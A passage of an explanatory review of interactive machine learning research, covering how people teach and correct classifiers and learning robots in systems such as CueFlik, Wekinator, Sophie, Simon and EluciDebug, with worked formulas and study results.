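Here d₊ is the image's distance from the nearest positive example (one that fits) and d₋ its distance from the nearest negative example. If the distances are 2 and 6, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An image that is equally far from both gets a score of 0.5. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so an image at distances of 20 and 60 also scores 0.75, even though it doesn't look much like any of the examples.

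The distance between two images is a weighted sum of simpler distances that compare their colours, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. The right weights depend on what the user has in mind. Suppose the positive examples are a yellow car and a yellow flower, and the negative example is a blue car. The colour distance is 1 between pictures of the same colour and 9 between yellow and blue, and the shape distance is 1 between two cars or two flowers and 9 between a car and a flower. If only colour counts, a new picture of a blue flower is 9 from the nearest positive example and 1 from the negative one, so it scores 0.1. If only shape counts, those distances are 1 and 9, and it scores 0.9.

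CueFlik works out the weights from the examples. It looks for those that make the following total as small as possible, where D(i, j) is the weighted distance between examples i and j:

Σ D(i, j) over pairs of positives + Σ D(i, j) over pairs of negatives + Σᵢ ln Σⱼ e^(−D(i, j)) over all examples

The first two sums are small when examples of the same class are close together. In the third, e^(−D) is near 1 for examples that are close and near 0 for those far apart, so the sum shrinks as examples move apart. Minimising the total therefore gives weights that bring each class together and separate it from the other. In the example, colour gets most of the weight because it brings the two yellow pictures together and separates them from the blue car. The total has a single lowest point, which standard methods find quickly. If the user has given no negative examples yet, CueFlik uses random search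 results instead.

CueFlik has no information about what a picture shows. When Fogarty and colleagues asked people to make up their own rules, some based them on ideas such as "sports action shots", and many of these rules worked surprisingly well. This is probably because action shots tend to look different from the other results for "football". For example, they may be close-ups that show little of the pitch. But when some people tried to refine a good visual rule with pictures that were related in meaning but looked quite different, the order of the results changed in ways they could not predict.

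### The fifty best and the fifty worst

Fogarty and colleagues made six interfaces to find out what CueFlik should show while someone is training a rule. Three displayed all the search results in order, and three displayed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Within each set, the interfaces differed in how they handled active learning, in which CueFlik picked out images about equally far from the nearest positive and negative examples. One interface put ten of these images in a separate pane, another mixed them in with the other results, and the third left them out.

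Twelve people used all six. For each task they received a sheet with ten printed images that shared some property, such as being product photos, and had up to two and a half minutes to train a rule that would rank such images highly. The researchers had removed those ten images from the search results, so nobody could label them or see where they ranked. They measured a rule's quality by the average number of places it moved the ten images up.

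People who saw only the best and worst matches made better rules (p ≈ 0.044), with fewer examples (p ≈ 0.013) and in less time (p ≈ 0.024). How CueFlik presented its actively chosen images had no detectable effect on the quality of the rules. People took longer when these images had their own pane than when CueFlik mixed them in, perhaps because the pane was small and needed more scrolling.

Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking draws attention to the middle, where CueFlik's ranking is least certain. Because no rule is perfect, people who look there always find something to correct and keep adding examples. CueFlik can't rank these images clearly because they are unusual in some way. As more of them become examples, CueFlik may start giving weight to irrelevant features they happen to share.

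This explanation fits all three results, but it also implies that labelling the active-learning images should have made the rules worse, because CueFlik selected those images for being borderline. The experiment found no sign of that, though the effect may have been too small to detect with twelve people and ten such images at a time. The experiment also did not show the benefit that active-learning theory predicts.

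The learning algorithm and the search results were the same with both displays, so any difference in quality had to come from the examples people gave. The display therefore affected what the model learned. Each person tried both displays, which reduces the influence of differences in skill. Still, with twelve people and a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for quality could easily have been a fluke and needed a second experiment.

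### Showing the variety

Showing the best and worst matches had changed two things at once, because people saw fewer images and saw only those that CueFlik classified with high certainty. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) then tested their suspicion that only the smaller number had helped. The best matches closely resemble examples the user has already given, so labelling more of them gives CueFlik little new information.

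Researchers designed overviews that show the variety within the matching images and within the rejected ones. One method picks images one at a time. It scores each candidate by how poorly the images already picked represent it, divided by how poorly the remaining images represent it. If both measures run from 0 to 1, an image unlike anything picked so far but typical of the rest might score 0.9/0.3 = 3. An image that resembles no others might score 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a near-copy of an image already picked might score 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The method picks the image with the highest score, then repeats the calculation. A second method arranges images along the main ways in which they vary.

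Twenty people compared four kinds of overview with the display of best and worst matches. Every display had 42 images on each side, so the number of images could not explain any difference. This time Amershi and colleagues measured quality by the average position of the ten target images among about 1,000, so lower numbers are better. They also looked for the point in each task when a person's rule first came within 5 percent of the best result it reached.

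| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average position at the best point | 149 | 128 |
| Time to reach it | 120 s | 108 s |
| Average position at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Total time | 176 s | 197 s |

The overviews led to better rules, both at the rules' best point and at the end. The difference in the time taken to reach the best point was small enough to be due to chance. Overviews that included groups of similar images did worse than those that used the same space for more variety, which supports the idea that the benefit came from variety.

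With every display, people kept going after their rule had stopped improving, and the rule got worse, which Amershi and colleagues call decay. One participant said that "as I kept going it did worse". The researchers' measure probably exaggerates the decay, because they could only identify the best point afterwards. If a rule's average position wandered at random between 140 and 220, its best position would be near 140 and its final position would average about 180. The rule would seem to have decayed by 40 places even if the later examples had done no harm overall. Even then, the extra work would have been wasted. After the best point, people continued for an average of 56 seconds when shown the best and worst matches, and 89 seconds when shown the overviews.

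The longer delay may be a side effect of showing varied images. The images that make good new examples are often those the model has not yet got right, so a display full of them can make a good rule look worse than it is. Users may need to see different images when deciding whether to stop than when choosing the next example.

### Undo, and a graph that people wanted to raise

People whose rules got worse had no easy way to return to an earlier version. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) argue that earlier research had assumed a person's job was to answer "what class is this object?" They wanted people to try out different labels and compare the resulting models. They added undo and redo to CueFlik, let users remove examples, and built a history display with pictures of each recent model's top results.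 Users could click a model there to restore it.

*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (2011), by the same researchers, summarises the results. When people could revise their work, they did so in 68 percent of tasks and ended up with better models in the same amount of time. According to the 2010 paper, this improvement was for difficult concepts. One participant said that training without revision felt "a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". Even with undo, models still got somewhat worse, since people had to notice the decline themselves.

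A user who can undo labels may withdraw a correct one because the model behaves better without it. The remaining labels then reflect how the user steered that model, and they may be a poor basis for training a different one. Annotators who compare answers for a reward model normally don't see how a judgement changes the model, so they have no reason to withdraw it on that basis.

The history display was less successful. People who had it spent more time and took more actions without making better models. It included a graph of each model's estimated reliability, which CueFlik calculated by leaving out each labelled example in turn, training on the others, and checking the prediction for the one left out. One of these users said, "I wanted the graph to go up". Labelling near-copies of existing examples can raise such a graph without improving the rule, much as held-back pixels from the same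 brushstroke could make a Crayons classifier look more accurate than it was.

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) combined experiments on people with simulations of a classifier that sorts text by sentiment. Letting people interactively change which features the classifier used did not improve it on average, and may have made it worse on new text. CueFlik's users gave examples rather than changing features, but the result is a reason not to assume that every form of interactive control helps.

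All three CueFlik studies came from the same group and used the same kind of image search. They give consistent evidence that the display matters, but little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. In their 2014 review, Amershi and colleagues draw on CueFlik and Wekinator to argue that a system and its users influence each other so closely that nobody can study one without the other.

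### Judging an instrument by playing it

With Wekinator, a composer might assign a soft hum to a low hand position in front of a webcam and a harsh buzz to a high one. A neural network learns from these examples and produces other sounds as the hand moves between and beyond the two positions. Wekinator can also train classifiers, which recognise separate gestures. To change an instrument, the user records more examples or deletes some, and retraining usually takes a few seconds at most.

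*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports three studies of people using the Wekinator. Seven composers met weekly for ten weeks and helped to improve the program. Twenty-one students each built two instruments for a course. A professional cellist trained eight classifiers to recognise aspects of her playing, such as bow speed and direction, from sensors built into the bow.

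They could all judge a model in two ways. In direct evaluation, they made gestures and listened to the sounds or watched the output. In cross-validation, Wekinator set aside part of the examples, trained on the rest, and measured the model's accuracy on the part set aside, repeating this until it had tested every example once. The composers used only direct evaluation. On average, the students used direct evaluation 4.8 times per task and cross-validation once. The cellist used them 5.4 and 1.8 times, respectively, though the study required her to try out and rate every version.

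Cross-validation took about a second, which made it convenient for comparing several algorithms on the same examples. The cellist used it this way when she already had a reasonably good model, or when a problem was so hard that she was trying one algorithm after another. Some students, however, treated a high score as reliable evidence of a good model.

Playing the model let people judge qualities that an accuracy figure doesn't measure. The cellist was less bothered by mistakes that a human cellist might easily make. As her bow moved along the string, she wanted the label to switch once, without flickering, from one end of the bow to the middle, and cared less about exactly where it switched. Performers could ignore errors on gestures they never planned to use. The composers often had no correct answer in mind. They valued sounds they had not expected, and sometimes added examples to make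 an instrument more complex.

Even where accuracy mattered, cross-validation could be misleading. Fiebrink and colleagues correlated the cellist's ratings of successive models with the models' cross-validation accuracy for six of her classifiers. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and accuracy rose and fell together in a straight line, and −1 that one fell steadily as the other rose.

| What the classifier recognised | Correlation |
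|---|---|
| Articulation (type of stroke) | 0.93 |
| Bow speed | 0.65 |
| Vertical position | −0.44 |
| On or off the string | −0.50 |
| Horizontal position | −0.59 |
| Bow direction | −0.74 |

These numbers are not very reliable, because they come from one musician and a classifier needed only three versions to be included. Three points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance.

The explanation for the negative ones is more convincing. In an early version of the horizontal-position classifier, every example of one class had the wrong label. The mistake was consistent, so the model learned it easily and scored well on the examples set aside for testing, which had the same wrong labels. The cellist discovered that the model was useless when she played. In other cases she had probably varied something else along with the feature she wanted to teach. If she had recorded all her up-bows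 on one string and all her down-bows on another, for example, a classifier that recognised only the string would get every test right and then fail when she changed strings.

Cross-validation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive later. Fiebrink and colleagues point out that this may not hold in interactive training, where people add examples to fix particular mistakes. They also question algorithms that allow errors on some training examples in exchange for better expected performance on new ones, since the training examples they get wrong may be the user's deliberate corrections.

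Reward models can have a similar problem. A high score on held-out comparisons shows that a model predicts the annotators' choices. If the annotators consistently preferred longer answers for no good reason, a model that had learned this preference would score well too, and someone would have to read the answers it favours to discover the bias.

### When the user changes instead

Because people could hear at once what a model had learned, they also changed what they were trying to do. Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because their first efforts failed or because the model responded unexpectedly well to a new gesture. Most of the composers started without a fixed set of gestures and found theirs by exploring. Several users compared this to practising a traditional instrument, and accepted that some of the improvement had to come from them.

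People became better teachers as well. Ten students said they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting the controller all the way instead of halfway. The cellist learned to vary the string, speed and bow position when a distinction was easy for the classifier to learn, so that it would cope with all of them. When a distinction was hard, she kept these constant at first so that the classes differed only in the distinction being taught.

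This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret as a test of the software. Students rated their classifiers' reliability 4.9 out of 5 on average, but they had been free to choose gestures that the classifiers could recognise. The flexibility also depends on the teacher being the model's user. A performer can avoid a gesture that an instrument handles badly, whereas an annotator has no control over what a chatbot's customers will ask.

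The cellist had less freedom, since her classifiers had to recognise established ways of playing. One of them kept confusing spiccato, in which the bow bounces separately for each note, with ricochet, in which the player throws the bow at the string and lets it bounce through several notes. She re-examined her technique and decided that her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. After she corrected it, she trained a better classifier and the cello sounded better.

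## 2006 to 2015: how people behave when they teach a machine

Wekinator's users became better teachers because they could hear what each example had changed. Between 2006 and 2015, other researchers studied what people choose to tell a machine when they teach it, and whether the learning algorithm uses that information as the teachers intended. They found that it often didn't, even when the teaching succeeded.

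### Rewards for what comes next

Several early reinforcement-learning systems let a person supply the reward, and their designers assumed that people would use it in the way the algorithm was designed for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption with a computer game in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot cook, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Players could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could attach the reward to an object by clicking on the object first.

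The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many players used them as hints. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so they could only have meant that she should use it next.

Sophie's algorithm, Q-learning, could not take such a hint. It stores a value for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest value. After every action it updates that action's value:

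new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × highest value available next − old value)

Suppose all values are zero and Sophie has just put down the eggs. The player clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1, hoping that Sophie will pick it up. The value of putting down the eggs rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The next time Sophie is in the same situation, it will put down the eggs again. The game recorded which object the player had clicked on, but the algorithm did not use this information.

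Players also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8 percent of their rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so Sophie's improvement cannot explain the bias. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. When a later experiment gave teachers a separate button for encouragement, they used the reward less for that purpose, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

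Generous rewards can mislead an algorithm that adds up future reward. Suppose a player gives 0.5 for every harmless action and 1 for the finished cake, which ends the round. Q-learning here multiplies a reward by 0.75 for each step of delay, so picking up the flour and putting it down forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2, twice as much as finishing the cake. Knox's TAMER system later avoided this problem by not adding up future rewards.

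A real player would probably stop rewarding the flour after a while. Of the 18 players, 17 taught Sophie to bake the cake, so the misunderstandings did not usually prevent learning, though they may have slowed it. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so it could use guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

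People also adapted to Sophie. Many tried object rewards at first and stopped when these seemed to have no special effect. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. In interviews, players said they had realised their feedback was helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Wekinator's users also adjusted their teaching, so this behaviour is not limited to one game. The figure of 70 percent is specific to the Sophie game and might change with a different task or a robot that reacted visibly to criticism.

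### Two examples at the boundary

When people teach with examples instead of rewards, they have to decide which examples to show. Suppose a robot has to learn which of 31 objects can be picked up with one hand, and the objects stand in a row from hardest to easiest to pick up. If the boundary lies between the 12th and 13th objects, a teacher can show the 12th as not graspable and the 13th as graspable. Any other boundary would contradict one of these labels, so two examples are enough.

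In learning theory, a teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits only one of the possible rules. The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class of rules is the largest among its members. For rules that divide a row of objects at a boundary, it is two, though one example at the end of the row is enough if all the objects have the same label.

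A good teacher can therefore save a learner a lot of work. The boundary among 31 objects can be in any of 32 places. A learner that chooses its own queries can halve the possibilities each time and find the boundary in five queries. If the objects arrive in random order, the learner needs about 21 on average to see both objects next to the boundary. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of slides from the University of Wisconsin, shows that in general the error falls roughly as 1/n with n random examples and as 1/2ⁿ with n queries, while a teacher needs only two examples.

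In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu examined whether people teach this way. They asked 31 people to arrange photographs of 31 objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, and to write "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The participants then taught the idea to a humanoid robot by holding up photographs and saying their labels, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze, but the participants did not know that it was learning nothing.

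Twenty people began with the most graspable object available, six began with the least graspable, and nobody began at the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. Participants used about eight cards on average. Khan and colleagues classed 14 people as an "extreme" group, who mostly began with one clear example of each class and then worked towards the boundary. Another 14 worked along the row from one end, and three showed only graspable objects.

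These three were all among the 16 people allowed to speak freely, and they explained to the robot why each object was graspable. Khan and colleagues suggest that such explanations made negative examples seem unnecessary. But if speaking freely had no effect, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three would be in that group.

### When clear examples are the better choice

Most participants said they had wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues show mathematically that this can be sensible if the learner does not know which feature matters. Two objects on either side of the boundary are almost equally graspable, so if one is red and the other blue, the learner might conclude that the difference is colour.

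Their model gives the objects several features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The true boundary is at 0.5 on graspability, and the other features are irrelevant. The learner picks one feature and one threshold at random from all those that fit the examples. If the teacher shows a positive example with graspability a and a negative one with graspability b, the expected error is

[(0.5 − b)² + (a − 0.5)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

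where c is the sum of the differences between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. The thresholds that fit the examples on graspability cover a length of a − b, and those on irrelevant features cover a length of c. A rule based on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time. A rule based on graspability is wrong only for objects between its threshold and 0.5. Averaging these errors over all the thresholds gives the formula.

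Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average, so nine irrelevant features give c = 3. Almost every rule that fits two examples right at the boundary then uses an irrelevant feature, so the error is 3/6, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Examples at the extremes, with a = 1 and b = 0, produce an error of 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Without irrelevant features, the error is 0.25 for examples at the extremes and approaches zero as the examples get closer to the boundary.

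As the teacher shows more examples, an irrelevant feature is less likely to separate all the positive ones from all the negative ones by chance, so the best examples move towards the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, the model's best positive example has a graspability of about 0.94 in the first pair, 0.82 in the second, 0.70 in the third and 0.61 in the fourth. People in the extreme group moved towards the boundary in a broadly similar way.

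The model shows that starting with clear examples can be reasonable, but not that people do it for this reason. The advantage after two examples is small, and Khan and colleagues built the model after seeing the results. The model also does not explain why just as many people worked along the row. Khan and colleagues proposed testing whether teachers start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features.

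### Telling people how to teach

People who do not find the best examples on their own might do so if told how. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, first had 24 people teach a robot called Simon to recognise a "house" made from two paper shapes. The top piece had to be a pink triangle and the bottom piece a square. The sizes of both pieces and the colour of the square did not matter.

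The quickest method takes five examples. The teacher shows a house, then another house that differs in every irrelevant feature, so that Simon can rule out all of those features at once. The teacher then shows three near misses that are not houses, changing the triangle's colour, the triangle's shape and the square's shape one at a time to prove that each matters. Only six of the 24 people gave enough information to leave a single possible rule, and they used more than ten examples on average.

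In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon. Without instructions, eight of them narrowed the possible rules to one. For their next concept, an "ice cream" consisting of a circle on a yellow triangle, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples and questions as they could, and explained the five-example method to the other ten. The explanation made teaching faster. Over the first five examples, Simon's score averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for the group that wasn't taught the method. But only three of the ten people who knew the method narrowed the possible rules to one.

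The near misses caused most of the trouble. For example, someone might show a circle on a green triangle, then a circle on a pink one. Each differs from an ice cream in only one property, as the method requires, but the second adds nothing because the first has already taught Simon that the triangle's colour matters.

Instructions worked better in a larger online study, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014). In its first experiment, 160 people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one with raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. Half received step-by-step instructions based on the same method.

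| | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Left only one possible rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Accuracy after that number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The program answered "Not sure" unless every remaining rule agreed, and this counted as a failure, so the low accuracy without instructions does not mean that it misclassified most faces. The faces may also have made the method easier to follow than Simon's shapes had. Each facial feature had only two possible values, so a teacher could not show one wrong value after another, as they could with the shapes' colours. Even so, only 17 of the 80 people with instructions followed them perfectly, while 57 reported no problems, so many had made mistakes without noticing.

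Later experiments in the study gave people looser advice, to vary the positive examples and choose negative ones that were almost positive. This also helped, though less than the step-by-step method did for faces. When 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals, those given the advice did better after five examples, but both groups ended close to perfect. Some people chose a panda as a near miss because it is a bear, but the program compared only colours, and by colour the panda was not a borderline case.

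People rarely found the theoretically best examples without help, whether they were teaching with photographs, paper shapes or cartoon faces. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. The advice to show borderline cases is the opposite of what follows from Khan and colleagues' model for the first examples, because the learners work differently. A nearest-neighbour program like the one for polar bears compares all its features at once, so it cannot rely on a single wrong one. Whoever writes instructions for teachers therefore has to know how the learner works, and the teachers have to know exactly what they want to teach.

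### Feedback about the reasons

A label can show that a model's prediction was wrong but not why. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) let 13 students with no background in computer science respond however they liked to an email classifier. The students worked with printouts of emails that had belonged to an employee of the energy company Enron. Each printout showed the folder the classifier had chosen and an explanation, such as a rule, a list of important words or a similar message. The students could write on the printouts, move them around and talk about them.

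The researchers sorted what the students said into 499 coded remarks, including praise, confusion and corrections. In the criticisms and suggestions, they counted 331 proposed changes. Of these, 53 percent concerned which words or other features the classifier should use, and another 12 percent concerned how much weight to give a feature. Some suggestions went beyond a list of words. One student proposed treating punctuation mistakes as a sign of a personal message, and another wanted a message filed as company news because the chairman had sent it.

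Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about 27 percent of the suggestions without major changes, and another 24 percent if the software had some common-sense knowledge about words. The students also overruled the classifier on 28 percent of the messages, and about one in five of these corrections was wrong, judging by where the employee had filed the message.

The exact proportions depend on this set-up. The explanations drew attention to words, and lists of important words prompted 69 percent of the suggestions about weights. Because everything was on paper, the students never saw whether a suggestion worked. But Sophie's players had also tried to communicate more than the interface allowed, and so had the people who explained graspability to a robot that was supposed to learn from their labels. Developers of language models later returned to richer feedback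 of this kind, in the form of written critiques and edits.

### Explaining corrections to a classifier

The next step was to let a working classifier use such feedback, and Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) tested ways of doing this in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, report that even simple corrections could improve accuracy in this line of work, but that some users' corrections made the predictions worse. Their own prototype let people ask why a message would go into a certain folder, then change the answer by adjusting the importance of words. Users had trouble deciding which words to adjust and understanding how parts of the system affected one another.

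Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tried to remove these barriers. In explanatory debugging, the software shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball. It started with only ten words, so users could see everything the classifier used. They could add or remove words and drag a bar to make a word more important for one of the sports.

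The classifier estimates how likely a word is in messages about a given sport:

(p + F) / (total of p for all words + total of F for all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the training messages about that sport. The other term, p, is normally 1 for every word and prevents the result from being zero. Dragging a word's bar up raises its p, as if the word had appeared more often. Suppose the ten words appear 30 times in total in the hockey messages, including one appearance of "goalie". The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 1)/(10 + 30), or 0.05. If the user raises its p to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 1)/(20 + 30), or 0.24. A message that mentions a goalie is now much more likely to go into the hockey folder, and the user did not have to find and label more messages about goalies.

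Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with five labelled messages about each sport. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
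|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with the words used during the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug's users made better classifiers than people who only gave labels when both groups worked with a small set of words. But when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, the classifiers from the label-only group did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting a classifier's reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. When examples are plentiful and quick to label, a learning algorithm may find the useful words without those corrections.

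Most of the 52 percent gain in understanding came from questions about words with no obvious connection to a topic. EluciDebug's users could see a display of important words during the test, so some of their advantage may have come from reading it. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions. EluciDebug showed this, but its users scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it.

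Offering people a new kind of feedback can also lead them to use an old one less. Three EluciDebug users labelled no messages, while everyone in the group without its explanations labelled at least 56. Still, people in that group often wanted the explanations, and one complained that there was "no way to highlight key words/terms".

### Choosing which errors matter

A classifier's owner may care more about what kinds of mistakes it makes than about why it makes each prediction. ManiMatrix, a 2010 system by Kapoor, Lee, Tan and Horvitz, displayed a classifier's accuracy and let users change its cost matrix, a table of how bad each kind of error is.

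How bad the user considers each error determines the threshold at which the software acts, as the utilities do in Horvitz's LookOut. If deleting a real message is ten times as bad as letting junk through, the software should delete a message only when the probability of junk is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the user considers both errors equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

Kulesza and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that ManiMatrix's users could change only the cost matrix. Someone whose classifier wrongly treated a friend's name as a sign of junk could make it less likely to delete messages, but could not make it ignore the name.

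## 2010 to 2016: how people respond to a learner's questions

Teachers often leave out the borderline examples that a learner needs, even after being told how to choose them. With active learning, the learner can query people for the missing examples, but this works only if they are able and willing to answer.

### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed that a learner should choose its queries by looking for disagreement among several models trained on the same labelled examples. The learner finds an item that half the models place in the class and half do not, asks the teacher to label it, and retrains all the models with the answer.

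Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, used this method for Simon, the robot that people taught to recognise a paper "house". The pieces came in three shapes, four colours and two sizes, and a house was any pink triangle on top of any square. Simon's committee was the set of all rules of this kind that fitted the examples so far.

Suppose the teacher first shows Simon a small pink triangle on a small green square and says that it is a house. The two pieces have six properties between them, and each may or may not matter, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. The teacher then shows another house, a large pink triangle on a large yellow square. Now neither the sizes nor the colour of the square can matter. Three properties are still in doubt, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules. These rules vote on each possible query:

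| Possible query | Votes for "house" | Votes for "not a house" |
|---|---|---|
| Pink triangle on a square | 8 | 0 |
| Green triangle on a square | 4 | 4 |
| Green circle on a square | 2 | 6 |
| Green circle on a triangle | 1 | 7 |

Simon asks about the green triangle on a square, because either answer will remove four rules. The teacher says it is not a house, so the top piece has to be pink. Simon then makes one query about the top piece's shape and another about the bottom piece's shape, and the answers leave a single rule.

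These three queries are near misses, the examples that Simon's teachers found hardest to choose for themselves. But a teacher can eliminate more possible rules with one example than Simon can with one query. The second house cut the number from 64 to 8, whereas a query that splits the committee evenly only halves it. Simon would have needed three queries to learn as much, because it had no advance information about which properties were irrelevant.

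Most learners have too many possible rules to count. Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed a version that needs only two at a time in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. The learner draws an unlabelled item at random, picks two random rules that fit the labels so far, and asks for the item's label only if the two rules disagree. They disagree half the time if the possible rules are evenly split on the item, but only 22 percent of the time if the split is seven to one (2 × 1/8 × 7/8). Freund and colleagues proved that for many kinds of rule the error falls exponentially with the number of queries. The 2017 method of learning rewards from human preferences also used disagreement among models to choose its queries.

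The proof assumes that the learner can represent the true rule and that an oracle gives only correct labels. Freund and colleagues call this their main unrealistic assumption. If the teacher carelessly agrees that the green triangle on a square is a house, the learner discards all four rules that require pink, including the right one, and no later answer can bring them back. Simon was partly protected because it counted how many examples each rule fitted and used the rules with the highest count, so later answers could outweigh a mistake. Counting does not help if the teacher ignores a question or cannot answer it.

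Cakmak and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for active learning came from experiments in which a program answered the queries. This practice continued for years. In 2018, *Textual Membership Queries* still used a simulated labeler because its method generated new texts in every run, which would have taken too much work to label by hand.

### Questions at the edge of recognition

Simon could ask about any combination of pieces because a person could recognise all of them. Other learners may construct queries that people can't recognise. The standard cautionary example is a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang on handwritten digits. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) gives the usual account, in which the learner wastes queries on artificial images that mean nothing to a person.

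Baum and Lang describe the experiment differently in a passage that *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) quotes. Their algorithm would have searched for the boundary between two digits by showing a person one artificial image after another to label. They expected people to make mistakes, so instead of asking for labels they let participants look through the images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability". Three algorithms that received extra ordinary examples instead all did better. Baum and Lang suspected that finding the boundary was beyond human ability.

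The experiment therefore shows that people were poor at locating a boundary, not that they failed to label individual images. Many researchers nevertheless concluded that constructed queries were impractical. *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example* (2013) mentions later work by Kudo and colleagues in which well-constructed queries did improve character recognition. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) still found no earlier attempt to construct such queries for text. Learners can avoid the problem by choosing queries from real items, as Freund and colleagues' version does.

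### Four ways for Simon to learn

Cakmak and colleagues wanted to know how people would react to Simon's questions. Twenty-four people each taught it four concepts, one in each of four modes:

- **Silent:** Simon asked nothing.
- **Constant:** Simon asked a question after every example the teacher labelled.
- **Conditional:** Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80 percent of the possible combinations would teach it nothing.
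- **On request:** Simon asked only when the teacher said, "do you have any questions?"

Simon asked questions by requesting a different top or bottom piece, and the teachers knew they could ignore these requests. In the conditional mode, whether Simon asked depended on how useful the teacher's examples were likely to be, but not on how disruptive the question would be, which Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting would have taken into account.

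The silent sessions appear to be the ones that Cakmak and Thomaz used in their study of optimal teaching, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence. Only six of the 24 people in that study taught the concept exactly. In all three questioning modes, Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples than in the silent sessions, and more people taught the concept exactly. The three modes did not differ significantly from one another.

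Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everyone began with the silent mode. People also taught a different concept in each mode, and some may have been easier to teach. But the questions plausibly helped, because they supplied the near misses that teachers tended to leave out.

The questions did not save a significant amount of time. In the silent mode, people overestimated how much Simon had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. When Simon asked questions, their estimates were closer but too low, and they kept teaching after Simon had found the right rule.

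People rated the constant mode the easiest, although the differences in ease were not significant. One said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think". The constant mode also gave people significantly less sense of control than any other mode, averaging 4.46 on a scale from 1 (complete control by the teacher) to 7 (complete control by Simon). Some people complained of being bombarded with questions.

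When Cakmak and colleagues asked 24 people to choose between the conditional and on-request modes, two thirds chose on-request. Those who preferred the conditional mode said that it took less effort and seemed more balanced. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, and some people may have chosen a mode because they had preferred the concept they taught with it.

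People answered the largest share of Simon's questions in the constant mode, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when Simon asked fewer. One reason may be that Simon could replace only one piece at a time. If a useful combination differed from the one on the table in both pieces, Simon first had to request a combination whose label it could already predict. This happened more often in the other two modes, and several people noticed. Some tested Simon on the combination it had just requested and found that it could already answer correctly. Teachers who started in control may also have been reluctant to change their plans for a later question.

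### How the result changed in the retelling

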